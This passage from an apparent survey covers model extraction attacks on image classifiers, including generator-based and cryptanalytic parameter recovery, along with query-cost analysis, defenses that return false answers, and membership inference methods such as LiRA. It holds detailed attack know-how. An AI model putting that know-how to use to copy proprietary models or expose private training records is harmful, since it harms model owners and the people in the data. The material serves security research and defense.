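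The estimate is useless when a service returns only labels, because a tiny change almost never switches the label. Two later attacks, Dual Students and DisGUIDE, avoid the estimate by training two substitutes and steering the generator toward images on which they disagree. The attacker can calculate this disagreement without extra queries to the target. The table also includes attacks by Sanyal and others and by Hong and others. It gives each copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the number of queries in parentheses. Oliynyk and colleagues compiled the figures from the original papers.

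| Attack | Target's accuracy | Copy, with probabilities | Copy, with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 95.5 | 88.1 (20 million) | not listed |
| *MAZE* | 92.3 | 89.9 (30 million) | not listed |
| Sanyal and others | 95.5 | 91.2 (8 million) | 84.5 (8 million) |
| Dual Students | 95.5 | 91.3 (20 million) | 78.7 (20 million) |
| DisGUIDE | 95.5 | 94.0 (20 million) | 87.9 (8 million) |
| Hong and others | 90.7 | 84.7 (13 million) | 29.6 (6 million) |

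These attacks can produce very good copies without any real images. DisGUIDE's copy came within 1.5 points of its target. With labels only, the copies were 6 to 13 points worse for three of the attacks and 55 points worse for the fourth.

Accuracy drops sharply with fewer than a few million queries. MEGEX, a variant for services that also explain each prediction, reached 72.1 percent accuracy with 1 million queries, 90.4 percent with 10 million and 92.3 percent with 20 million. Beyond 20 million, more queries add little. DFME improved by 1.8 points when it used 30 million queries instead of 20 million.

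DFME's queries can also be compared with real images, because Shafran and colleagues attacked the same target using CIFAR-10 images. Interpolating between their results for 5,000 and 25,000 images suggests that an attacker would need about 15,000 images to match DFME's 88.1 percent. DFME used 20 million queries, or about 1,300 for each CIFAR-10 image it replaced.

### What the extra queries cost

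A high exchange rate matters only if queries are expensive or the service limits them. Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants an accurate model has succeeded only if copying it costs less than building it. Suppose the owner labels $n$ examples at a price of $p$ each, after spending $c$ on collecting each one, while the attacker sends $n_a$ queries with costs of $p_a$ and $c_a$. The attack is then worthwhile if

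$$n\,(p+c)>n_a\,(p_a+c_a).$$

For CIFAR-10, they treat the photographs as free and estimate that labeling all 60,000 would cost $2,400 on Amazon SageMaker, at 4 cents each, or $2,000 on Google Cloud. Using the Amazon figure, DFME's 20 million queries are cheaper than labeling only if each costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who sends 3,000 real images, 5 percent of the dataset, can pay up to 80 cents per query before the total exceeds the cost of labeling.

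That comparison is uneven because 3,000 images produce a much worse copy than DFME does. Even 5,000 gave only 79 percent accuracy. To make a copy as good as DFME's, the attacker would need about 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and could pay up to 16 cents per query. That is still more than a thousand times DFME's limit, so the conclusion holds.

Oliynyk and colleagues put the usual price in 2023 at about $0.001 per query for the first million, with discounts after that. At that rate, 45,000 CINIC-10 queries would cost $45, and needing 7,000 images instead of 1,000 to reach a given fidelity would add only $6. Twenty million queries would cost up to $20,000, over eight times the labeling bill for the whole dataset. Another generator-based attack would cost $360,000 on Amazon, by its developers' estimate.

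These figures leave out computing costs on both sides, and CIFAR-10 is unusually cheap to label. Shafran and colleagues note that medical data will most likely cost more to collect and label, so even a large number of queries might be cheap by comparison. The risk of detection also limits the attacker, because a service owner is much more likely to notice 20 million strange images than 45,000 photographs of animals and vehicles.

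### Knowledge from pretrained models

Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs either in-distribution data or a very large number of queries, unless the target's answers to other inputs happen to be informative about the task. The 2025 results of Oliynyk and colleagues look like a counterexample. They used active learning to choose 10,000 generated images and copied their three targets with 76 to 79 percent fidelity. Their best copy was 78.5 percent accurate, about the same as Dual Students achieved with labels only and 20 million queries.

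Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Shafran and colleagues require a copy that does the task nearly as well as the target, and that best copy's target was 93.6 percent accurate. The copy's fidelity was also lower than the attacker could have got with 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. So the 2025 attack shows that an attacker can make a mediocre copy without similar data or millions of queries, but the claim that a good copy needs one or the other still stands for CIFAR-10.

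But the 2025 attacker did get a mediocre copy with 10,000 queries, which an untrained generator can't do. The most likely reason is that the attacker had a good deal of prior knowledge in another form. The images came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. According to Oliynyk, its training data, LAION-5B, did not include CIFAR-10, the target's training set. But the generator had learned from other pictures what cats and trucks look like. The attacker also knew the target's ten classes and typed them into the prompts, with more than 30 different prompts for birds alone.

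The generated images could look quite realistic. Oliynyk showed 241 people ten pairs of images, each with one from CIFAR-10 and one from the generator, and asked which was real. They got fewer than five right on average, no better than guessing. Oliynyk had picked the pairs by hand and avoided obvious failures, so the test measures the generator at its best.

Pretraining the substitute seems to help most when the query images are poor. With 10,000 randomly chosen generated images, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 71 to 73 percent fidelity, while the small network without pretraining reached only 38 to 49 percent. The two networks also differ in design, which could explain some of that gap. However, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images the gap was only 10 to 13 percentage points, compared with 24 to 32 for the generated images.

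The generator helped even without pretrained weights. In the same experiments, the small network copied the two targets without pretraining with about 67 percent accuracy, using 45,000 generated images. Truong and colleagues did no better than guessing when they queried with random noise, even though they received probabilities.

QUDA also fits this explanation. It used 100,000 queries, far fewer than DFME or MAZE, and reached 70.3 percent accuracy against the target's 81.7 percent. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues list QUDA among the attacks that can start from a pretrained generator. They argue that researchers should report pretrained models as part of what the attacker knows.

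Shafran and colleagues are therefore right that an attacker needs prior knowledge, but it doesn't have to come from the attacker's own images. Anyone can download a pretrained network and an image generator, so the owner of a model for common animals and vehicles can't assume an attacker lacks that knowledge. The owner of a model that grades retina scans may be safer, since Oliynyk and colleagues caution that useful pretrained models are not equally available for every task. None of these experiments tried a generated-image attack on such a specialized model.

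## Why can queries unlike the training data still reveal a model?

An attacker who queried a classifier of animals and vehicles with photographs of house numbers learned something about it, though much less than they would have with images like its training data. This is possible only if the model's answers to house numbers are related to its answers to animals and vehicles. Learning theory gives a guarantee that depends on how strong this relation is. In some models it is so strong that the answers to a few meaningless inputs determine the answer to every other input.

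### A bound on disagreement

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by somebody else. One of their lemmas applies directly to extraction. Let $Q$ be the query distribution and $P$ the training distribution, and suppose that the target $f$ and the substitute $\hat f$ belong to the same class of models $H$, such as all networks with a certain architecture. Then

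$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big]\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big]+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q).$$

The left side is the share of in-distribution inputs on which the two models disagree, or one minus the fidelity. The first term on the right is their disagreement on the attacker's kind of queries. The last term contains the divergence between the two distributions,

$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[h(x)\neq h'(x)\big]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[h(x)\neq h'(x)\big]\Big|.$$

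Two models in the class may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs of models. The bound follows because the target and the substitute are one of those pairs. Ben-David and colleagues state the lemma for models with two output labels, but the same argument works for any number of labels.

If half the divergence is 0.3 and the substitute disagrees with the target on 10 percent of inputs like the attacker's queries, the bound guarantees a fidelity of at least 60 percent. The attacker can push the 10 percent toward zero by sending more queries, but the guarantee will never rise above 70 percent. The attacker needs queries from a different source to raise it further.

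An attacker who has some in-distribution images can also reduce the penalty by giving them more weight in training. If these images get a weight of $\alpha$ and the others a weight of $1-\alpha$, the penalty falls to $(1-\alpha)$ times half the divergence. But the substitute then depends heavily on a small sample.

Extraction is easier than the problem Ben-David and colleagues studied. Their main bound includes an extra term for differences in how examples should be labeled. For example, a spam filter can fail for a new user who has a different idea of what spam is. In extraction this term is zero, because the same target model answers every query and the attacker only wants to match it.

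When the divergence is large, the attack may still succeed or it may fail, because the divergence depends on the worst pair of models in the class. Suppose the target labels numbers as "low" or "high" according to a secret cutoff. The training distribution covers 0 to 0.5, and the attacker queries only numbers between 0.5 and 1. Models with cutoffs at 0 and 0.5 disagree on all of the training distribution and on none of the queries, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. If the target's cutoff is 0.7, the attacker will still find it and copy the model perfectly. If the cutoff is 0.2, every query returns "high" and the attacker learns only that the cutoff is below 0.5. A substitute with a cutoff of 0.5 would disagree with the target on 60 percent of the training distribution.

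The bound is just as uninformative for many real attacks. Atli and colleagues copied a traffic-sign classifier using ImageNet photographs, which a detector could distinguish from traffic-sign images with 99 percent accuracy. A network of the same kind as the target could presumably learn to make the same distinction. It would then disagree with a network that gives every image the same label on about 99 percent of one image collection and 1 percent of the other. Half the divergence would therefore be at least 0.98, and the guaranteed fidelity at most 2 percent. The actual copy reached 97 percent of the target's accuracy.

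### A boundary that continues outside the task

Shafran and colleagues use a simple example to explain when unrelated queries are informative. Each input is a point $(x,y)$, and the model separates two classes by the line $y=\alpha x$. Only inputs with $x$ between 20 and 80 belong to the task. The attacker doesn't know this and can query anywhere from 0 to 100.

When the model is a single line, the attacker needs to find only one parameter, its slope $\alpha$. Shafran and colleagues say two points are enough, and these can come from anywhere because the line is the same inside and outside the task region.

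Now suppose the model follows a different line on each side of the task region. Each new line has a slope and an intercept, so there are five parameters in total, and the attacker needs at least six points. With two extra lines on each side, there are nine parameters and the attacker needs at least ten points. The boundary inside the task region hasn't changed, so an attacker who knew where that region was would still need only two points.

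The exact counts matter less than the comparison. One precise point on the boundary would determine a line through the origin, but an attacker who receives only labels would need many queries to locate even one such point. Two lines through the origin that agree outside the task region must also agree inside it. The divergence can be large when the boundary is made of independent pieces, because two models can then agree everywhere outside the region and still differ inside it.

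Neural networks fall somewhere in between. They are flexible enough to behave independently in different regions of the input space, but ordinary training doesn't push them to. The same weights that recognize a truck also process a house number, and the network's output depends on the edges and shapes those weights detect. Experiments are needed to determine how much an attacker can learn from this.

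### Giving false answers to unfamiliar queries

Shafran and colleagues tested this by changing the target's answers while keeping the attacker's queries the same. They combined the original model with a second one that gives false answers. The user gets the original model's answer if that model's confidence in the query is above a threshold, and a false answer otherwise.

To make fewer unfamiliar images pass, they calculated confidence at a higher softmax temperature $T$, which means dividing every class score by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

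$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

Scores of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" give a confidence of 99.3 percent at the usual temperature of 1, but 92.4 percent at a temperature of 2.

The false answers had to look plausible and be consistent, or the attacker could have spotted them or averaged them away. Shafran and colleagues prepared them as follows:

1. For each class, they recorded the scores that the original model gives to 5,000 training images and fitted a statistical model to them, from which they could draw new, realistic scores.
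2. They grouped the images of each class into five clusters by appearance.
3. They assigned each cluster to a class other than its own.
4. When a query falls below the threshold, the system finds the nearest cluster and returns scores drawn for the class assigned to it.

The third step, reassignment, prevents leaks. Without it, an unusual cat photograph that fell below the threshold would land in a cat cluster and still get the answer "cat". In a comparison of several versions, this step made the biggest difference.

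The attackers had different shares of the training images and added extra queries. They added as many queries as there were images in the training set, except for the generator-based DFME, which used 20 million. Against the original CIFAR-10 model, the extra queries helped a lot if the attacker had few training images. Against the modified model, accuracy fell close to or below what the attacker would have reached without them. The same happened when attackers added ImageNet photographs in attacks on the Knockoff Nets classifiers of birds, indoor scenes and everyday objects. The effect was weaker for some kinds of text.

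An attack can end up below that level because the substitute learns the false boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the substitute agreed with the false answers more often than chance, so it had used some of its capacity to learn them. Some of the attacker's in-distribution images, which are the most valuable data, also fall below the threshold and get wrong labels.

Since only the answers changed, this is good evidence that the extra queries had helped because the original model's answers to unfamiliar images were informative. If anything, the result shows that such queries are useful against an ordinary model, because changing the answers would have removed little benefit if they had been uninformative.

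Shafran and colleagues used the same kind of threshold to estimate that 1 in 10 million random images is in-distribution. Their figure is the share of random images that the CIFAR-10 model classifies with more than 90 percent confidence at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 1, the share is 59 percent. The random images are of the same kind in both cases, so the estimate depends on the threshold rather than on how common realistic images are. Random pixels almost never resemble a photograph, so the true share is probably far lower.

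### Adaptive Misinformation

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposes a defense based on the observation that attacks of the time mostly used out-of-distribution queries, which tended to produce less confident predictions than ordinary users' queries. The defense returns the model's real predictions when confidence is high and misleading ones otherwise.

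It differs from the system of Shafran and colleagues in two ways. The owner trains the main model to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it sees images from an outside collection, a method called outlier exposure, so the threshold separates the two kinds of queries better. The misleading answers come from a second network, which the owner trains to give the correct class a low probability. If $y_{\max}$ is the main model's confidence and $\tau$ the threshold, the user receives

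$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\tilde f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}},$$

where $\tilde f$ is the misleading network and $\nu=1000$. The switch is very abrupt. A query whose confidence is 0.01 above the threshold gets an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005, so its answer is almost entirely real.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their defense by running Knockoff Nets against a classifier of 17 kinds of flowers, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs as queries. The copy was only 14.3 percent accurate, where guessing would give about 6 percent. Under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defense that distorts every answer, the copy was 63.6 percent accurate. Both defenses reduced the accuracy of the owner's model for honest users from 98.2 percent to about 91 percent. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report settings that lower a copy's accuracy by up to 40 percent while reducing accuracy for honest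 users by less than 0.5 percent.

The comparison with Prediction Poisoning also shows how much information an answer can contain besides its top label. When the owner increased the distortion until the flower model's accuracy for honest users was zero, the copy was still about 50 percent accurate. The top label was always wrong, but the other probabilities were still related to the original ones. The misleading network avoids this because its outputs are not correlated with the real answers.

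Kariyappa and Qureshi note that an attacker who knows about the defense could train only on high-confidence answers, since these are more likely to be real. But few of the attacker's queries would get real answers, so the attack would need many more queries. The owner could also adjust the misleading network so that its answers are as confident as the real network's.

An attacker could also search for images that the model classifies with high confidence, as Black-Box Ripper does. The finished images would pass the threshold and get real answers even though they look nothing like the training data. But the search might never produce such images, because the false answers to its early images would misdirect it. Neither group tested this kind of attack.

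### In-distribution queries and honest users

False answers barely affect an attacker whose data resembles the training data, because the attacker's queries look just like those of honest users. An owner who gives correct answers for a radiologist's X-rays must also give them for an attacker's X-rays from the same hospital. Shafran and colleagues conclude that no defense can stop such an attacker without making the model less useful for its real task. Defenses that give false answers therefore make similar data more valuable to an attacker. An attacker without it can partly compensate by sending many other images to an ordinary model, but this works much less well against a well-defended one.

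The drawback for the owner is that confidence is an imperfect detector, so some legitimate queries fall below the threshold and are mistaken for attacks. The table gives Shafran and colleagues' results, in percentages, for their CIFAR-10 model, which was 95.5 percent accurate before they changed it.

| Confidence threshold | Honest queries given false answers, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Honest queries given false answers, $T=2$ | Accuracy, $T=2$ |
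|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.5 | 94.5 | 7.4 | 91.4 |
| 90 | 4.7 | 93.2 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| 95 | 6.5 | 92.0 | 40.5 | 60.4 |
| 99 | 10.6 | 88.9 | 99.7 | 2.3 |

Accuracy falls by less than the share of false answers because the model would have misclassified some of those images anyway. At the strictest setting, nearly everyone gets a false answer, and accuracy is worse than guessing because the system is designed to avoid the correct class.

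The higher temperature blocks unfamiliar queries better, but at thresholds of 95 percent and above it ruins the model for honest users. Shafran and colleagues say they built the system as an experiment, not a defense, so this doesn't undermine their finding, but an owner can't simply copy their strictest settings. Adaptive Misinformation seems to have a better trade-off, perhaps because of outlier exposure. But its tests drew the honest queries from the same dataset as the training images, so users with a different camera or an unusual patient would probably get more false answers than these figures suggest, and would have no way of knowing the answers were false.

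### Solving for the parameters

With a simple enough model, an attacker doesn't need to train a substitute on realistic data at all, because each answer is an equation in the model's unknown parameters. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* demonstrates this for logistic regression, which assigns an input to one of two classes with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\beta)}}$$

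when there are two features. Rearranging gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\beta,$$

which is linear in the three unknowns. Suppose the attacker sends $(0,0)$ and receives a probability of 0.269. The left side is then −1, so $\beta=-1$. The input $(1,0)$ returns 0.731, which gives $w_1+\beta=1$ and therefore $w_1=2$. Finally, $(0,1)$ returns 0.018, which gives $w_2+\beta=-4$ and $w_2=-3$. After three queries, the attacker can calculate the model's answer to any input.

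If the features were age and income, the first query would describe a newborn with no income, but the algebra would still work. Extracting a model with $d$ features takes $d+1$ queries, which can be random as long as none is redundant. The number doesn't depend on how many records the owner trained the model on. In the experiments, the attack took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and it would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices at the time.

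For models with more classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker solves them approximately by adjusting the copy's parameters until they fit the model's answers. One such model, trained on census data, had 530 unknown parameters, and 530 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with it on every tested input. A small neural network trained on the same data had 2,225 parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the network on 98.2 percent of real census records, and with 11,125 queries on 99.96 percent. The queries were random, so the attacker needed no real records to build these copies.

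Decision trees need a different method, because they use a series of yes-or-no questions to send each input to one of a fixed number of endpoints. The confidence value often identifies the endpoint. The attacker starts with a random input, changes one feature at a time, and works out the questions from when the endpoint changes. Copying a credit-scoring tree on BigML took 1,150 queries.

An attacker who starts without data like the training data can even end up with some. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, stores some of its training examples and compares every new input with them, so the stored examples are among the unknowns in the equations. Starting from random guesses, the experimenters recovered recognizable versions of the 20 training images stored in a digit classifier.

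These attacks depend on probabilities. When a service returned only labels, comparable attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Finding where a network's units switch on

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that an attacker can also recover the parameters of small ReLU networks almost exactly. They treat extraction like breaking a cipher, where the attacker chooses inputs for what they reveal about a secret key. A network with one layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, computes

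$$f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The output changes linearly with the input except where a unit switches on or off. A critical point is an input where exactly one unit switches. An attacker can find critical points by querying inputs along a straight line and looking for sudden changes in the output's slope.

At a critical point $x$, the attacker takes a tiny step of size $\varepsilon$ forward and backward in a direction $u$ and computes

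$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon u)+f(x-\varepsilon u)-2f(x)}{\varepsilon}=a_j\,|w_j\cdot u|.$$

All the other units behave linearly near this point, so their contributions cancel. What remains depends only on unit $j$.

For example, the network $f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2-1)$ has a single unit and a critical point at $(1,1)$. Adding the outputs one unit to either side of this point gives 6 along $x_1$ and 3 along $x_2$, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Changing both inputs together by one unit in each direction gives a sum of 3. The sum would have been 9 if the two weights had the same sign, so they must have opposite signs. The weights are therefore proportional to 2 and −1, and because the unit's input is zero at $(1,1)$, its constant must be −1 on the same scale. The scale doesn't matter because the outgoing weight can compensate for it.

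These measurements don't show which side of the critical point the unit is active on. They would be the same if the weights were −2 and 1 and the constant were 1, which would make the unit active on the other side. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the attack in three steps: finding critical points, recovering each unit's weights up to scale, and working out on which side the unit is active. A single critical point may not reveal all of a unit's weights, so the attacker combines measurements from several points that belong to the same unit. After solving the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

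As *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) points out, the queries are random numbers or calculated points that expose the parameters, so they don't need to be realistic images. The table shows some of the networks researchers have extracted. "Layer sizes" gives the number of inputs, units in each hidden layer and outputs. The label-only results come from *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), which used untrained networks with random weights.

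| Year | Target returns | Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | exact score | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million |
| 2020 | exact score | 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| 2020 | exact score | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 |
| 2024 | label | 2048-4-1 | 8,201 | 10.5 million |
| 2024 | label | 512-2-1 | 1,029 | 670,000 |
| 2024 | label | 32-2-2-1 | 75 | 160,000 |

For the largest network in the table, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input. But these networks are tiny compared with an ordinary image classifier, which has millions of parameters. With exact scores, the attack took about 30 queries per parameter on the largest network and about 200 on the deepest one. With labels, it took more than 2,000 queries per parameter on the smallest network.

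Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as inputs and receives the output with full 64-bit precision. An ordinary image service would not meet these conditions, because pixels have only 256 possible values and an attacker can't change one by a trillionth. The 2020 attack needed a manageable number of queries but took exponential time in the general case. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) eliminated the exponential running time, but its attack still can't handle smooth units such as the sigmoid, because they have no critical points.

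Researchers relaxed several of the other conditions in 2026. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the architecture. In *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), Abad, Carlet and colleagues make the estimates more accurate by using all of a network's outputs instead of one. They tested this at 64, 32 and 16 bits of precision. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes a polynomial-time method for finding the active side of every unit from labels alone.

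Among the label-only results, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) covers the deepest networks. Its attack extracted trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 percent of test inputs, but the attack still needed a substantial number of queries. The test inputs were random numbers, so this figure doesn't measure fidelity on realistic data. The attack also missed units that never or almost never switch on. If such a unit switches on for real inputs, the copy could match the original less well on the training distribution than on random inputs, and the attacker's choice of inputs would matter again.

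### Training a copy on unrelated images

No one has extracted a large image classifier parameter by parameter, so an attacker has to train a copy of it from examples. Distillation uses the same training step, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher", but the person training the student has the teacher on their own computer and can query it freely. Research on distillation therefore shows how well a student can learn from examples unrelated to the teacher's training data when the number of queries hardly matters.

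Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, trained students on up to 50,000 images, some of them artificial, from many sources. The "shaders" are abstract, colorful patterns drawn by 1,089 small graphics programs, and the "shapes" are randomly arranged circles, squares and triangles in plain colors. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent for four teachers.

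| Images used for distillation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training images | 96.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 | 98.6 |
| ImageNet without the teacher's classes | 94.7 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 98.6 |
| Shaders | 94.0 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 98.5 |
| Food photographs | 93.2 | 71.5 | 60.9 | 97.6 |
| Shapes | 92.1 | 66.0 | 42.2 | 98.1 |
| Random noise | 69.2 | 22.1 | 3.4 | 54.6 |
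| Aircraft photographs | 11.4 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 59.0 |
| *Teacher's own accuracy* | 95.5 | 77.5 | 91.4 | 97.8 |

For CIFAR-10, a student trained on abstract patterns came within two points of the accuracy of one trained on the training images, while a student trained on photographs of aircraft did little better than guessing. The aircraft photographs resemble part of the training data more than any pattern does, since "airplane" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But the teacher gives most of them the same few labels, so the student learns almost nothing about the other classes.

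Frank and Davis measured how evenly the teacher's predictions were spread across the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, the training images scored 0.999, the shaders 0.939 and the worst collection 0.116. Evenness isn't the only factor, since the shapes scored higher than the food photographs (0.801 against 0.711) but produced a slightly worse student. Frank and Davis also consider variety within each class and information about the boundaries between classes important.

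Similarity to the training data still helps. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) compared noise, synthetic images and natural images for distilling a CIFAR-10 teacher. The closer a collection was to the training data, the better it worked, even when the teacher's predictions were balanced across the classes. Three kinds of images are too few to tell whether closeness or variety was responsible. For the pet classifier in the table above, shaders gave a better student than food photographs did, but that student was still at least 12 points less accurate than those trained on pet or ImageNet photographs. Telling one breed from another probably depends on details that abstract patterns don't contain.

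The results for the CIFAR-10 teacher depended heavily on altering the images during training. Frank and Davis went through their collections 400 times, each time distorting the images and blending pairs of them. If the teacher answered every altered image, as their description implies, 50,000 images led to 20 million queries, as many as DFME used. They also trained students without any alterations, so that the teacher saw only the 50,000 originals:

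| Alterations | CIFAR-10 images | Shaders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong distortion and blending | 95.7 | 94.0 | 1.7 |
| None | 87.3 | 31.8 | 55.5 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that many queries can make up for dissimilar data. The right images had an enormous advantage when the teacher was queried on 50,000 different inputs, but almost none when it was queried on up to 20 million. Alterations also make the inputs more varied, so the number of inputs isn't the only thing that changed. But extra queries help mainly when they differ from earlier ones, and repeating the same 50,000 shaders 400 times did not help much.

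The alterations may also explain why random noise produced a student with 69 percent accuracy for Frank and Davis but only 10 percent for Truong and colleagues, who attacked a CIFAR-10 model. Frank and Davis also matched the noise's colors to CIFAR-10 and picked images to balance the teacher's predictions, which takes further queries.

An attacker can get enough variety from a single picture. Frank and Davis reran a method by Asano and Saeed that trains a student on random crops of one large photograph. The student of a CIFAR-10 teacher reached 93.7 percent accuracy with a picture of animals and 93.5 percent with a picture of a city, compared with 95.5 percent for a student trained on CIFAR-10. The gap was wider for CIFAR-100, at 69 to 71 percent compared with 79 percent. A large, busy photograph contains many edges, textures and objects at different sizes, and these are apparently enough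 to show how the teacher responds to most of what appears in a small image.

Dissimilar images do worse against stronger teachers. When Frank and Davis used a vision transformer with 98.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the teacher, the student trained on the original images reached 97.5 percent, but the one trained on shaders reached only 83.3 percent. Tripling the passes to 1,200 raised the shader-trained student's accuracy by more than 7 points, so more queries were still narrowing the gap. At 50,000 images per pass, however, that student had seen up to 60 million inputs.

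## How closely must an attacker's data match for membership inference to work?

Inputs like the training data help an attacker copy a model, but an attacker can't tell whether a record was in the training set from how closely it resembles that data. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on half of its X-rays. The other half came from the same machines and similar patients, so X-rays from both halves look equally typical. To infer membership, an attacker has to work out which half a given X-ray belongs to.

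High confidence often doesn't help the attacker either. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's training images. Models trained on a certain photograph of a ship gave its correct class a probability between 99.99 and 100 percent, and models not trained on it gave almost the same range, 99.98 to 100 percent. If the non-members came from another source, the attacker could often recognize them by their content. Such a shift between members and non-members therefore makes an attack look stronger, as *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found with synthetic data.

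The attacker needs to estimate what the target model would output for a record if that record had not been in its training data. Shadow models provide this estimate, and training them on data similar to the target's can improve it.

### From shadow models to LiRA

In the original shadow-model attack, Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each class, because a classifier's typical outputs differ between classes. But each attack model applies the same rule to every record in its class. Because it receives only the probabilities, it may fail to distinguish a clear photograph of a cat that the target was not trained on from a blurry one that the target has memorized.

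The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, avoids this by considering each record separately:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples from the training distribution, and include the tested record in half of them.
2. Note the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's true class, and convert it to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the rest.
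4. Query the target with the record and compare how well the two distributions fit its answer.

The conversion in the second step spreads out probabilities close to 1, and the results are approximately normal. The attacker then computes

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N\big(\phi(p);\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2\big)}{\mathcal N\big(\phi(p);\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2\big)},$$

where $p$ is now the target's probability and $\mathcal N(z;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height at $z$ of a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A value above 1 favors membership. Attackers who want few false positives set a much higher threshold.

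For example, suppose the target gives each of two images a probability of 99 percent, so $\phi(p)$ is about 4.6 for both. Image A is hard to classify and image B is easy. All the standard deviations are 1.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $\phi$ without the image in training | 2 | 6 |
| Mean of $\phi$ with the image in training | 5 | 7 |
| $\Lambda$ when the target's $\phi$ is 4.6 | 27 | 0.15 |

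The same confidence is good evidence that image A was in the training set but evidence that image B wasn't. An attacker using a single confidence threshold would have to classify both images the same way.

An "offline" version of the attack takes less compute. The attacker trains shadow models only on data that excludes the record, then estimates how often such a model would be at least as confident as the target, which is about 0.5 percent of the time for image A and 92 percent for image B. The attacker can train these models before knowing which records to test.

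LiRA's advantage is mainly at low false-positive rates. In tests by Carlini and colleagues at a rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA identified 8.4 percent of the training set members for a CIFAR-10 model and 27.6 percent for a CIFAR-100 model, while the original shadow-model attack identified 0.3 and 1.6 percent. The difference in average accuracy was much smaller, with LiRA scoring 63.8 and 82.6 percent and the older attack 59.6 and 74.5 percent.

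### Shadow data from another source

Shokri and colleagues tested noisy shadow data using records of places people had visited in Bangkok. Each record has 446 yes-or-no features showing whether a user had been to a certain area or kind of venue. The target model sorted users into 30 types. To add noise, they randomly altered 10 or 20 percent of the features in the shadow data. The last column of the table is calculated from precision and recall.

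| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.678 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 10 percent noise | 0.666 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 20 percent noise | 0.613 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Altering 10 percent of the features in the shadow data made almost no difference. Altering 20 percent cut the attack's precision advantage over random guessing (0.5) by more than a third. Shokri and colleagues conclude that the attack is robust to inaccurate assumptions about the training distribution. But even with real shadow data, the attack wrongly flagged nearly half of the non-members, so its precision had little room to fall. Random noise is also a mild mismatch, because the shadow data still includes every type of user.

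Carlini and colleagues ran a similar test of LiRA using CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The attack worked equally well whether or not the shadow models' training images overlapped with the target's. The attacker therefore needs data from the right distribution but doesn't need the owner's records. When the target's training images came from CIFAR-10 and the shadow models' images came from ImageNet, the true-positive rate fell. Surprisingly, the AUROC, which averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, was much higher, and Carlini and colleagues don't explain why.

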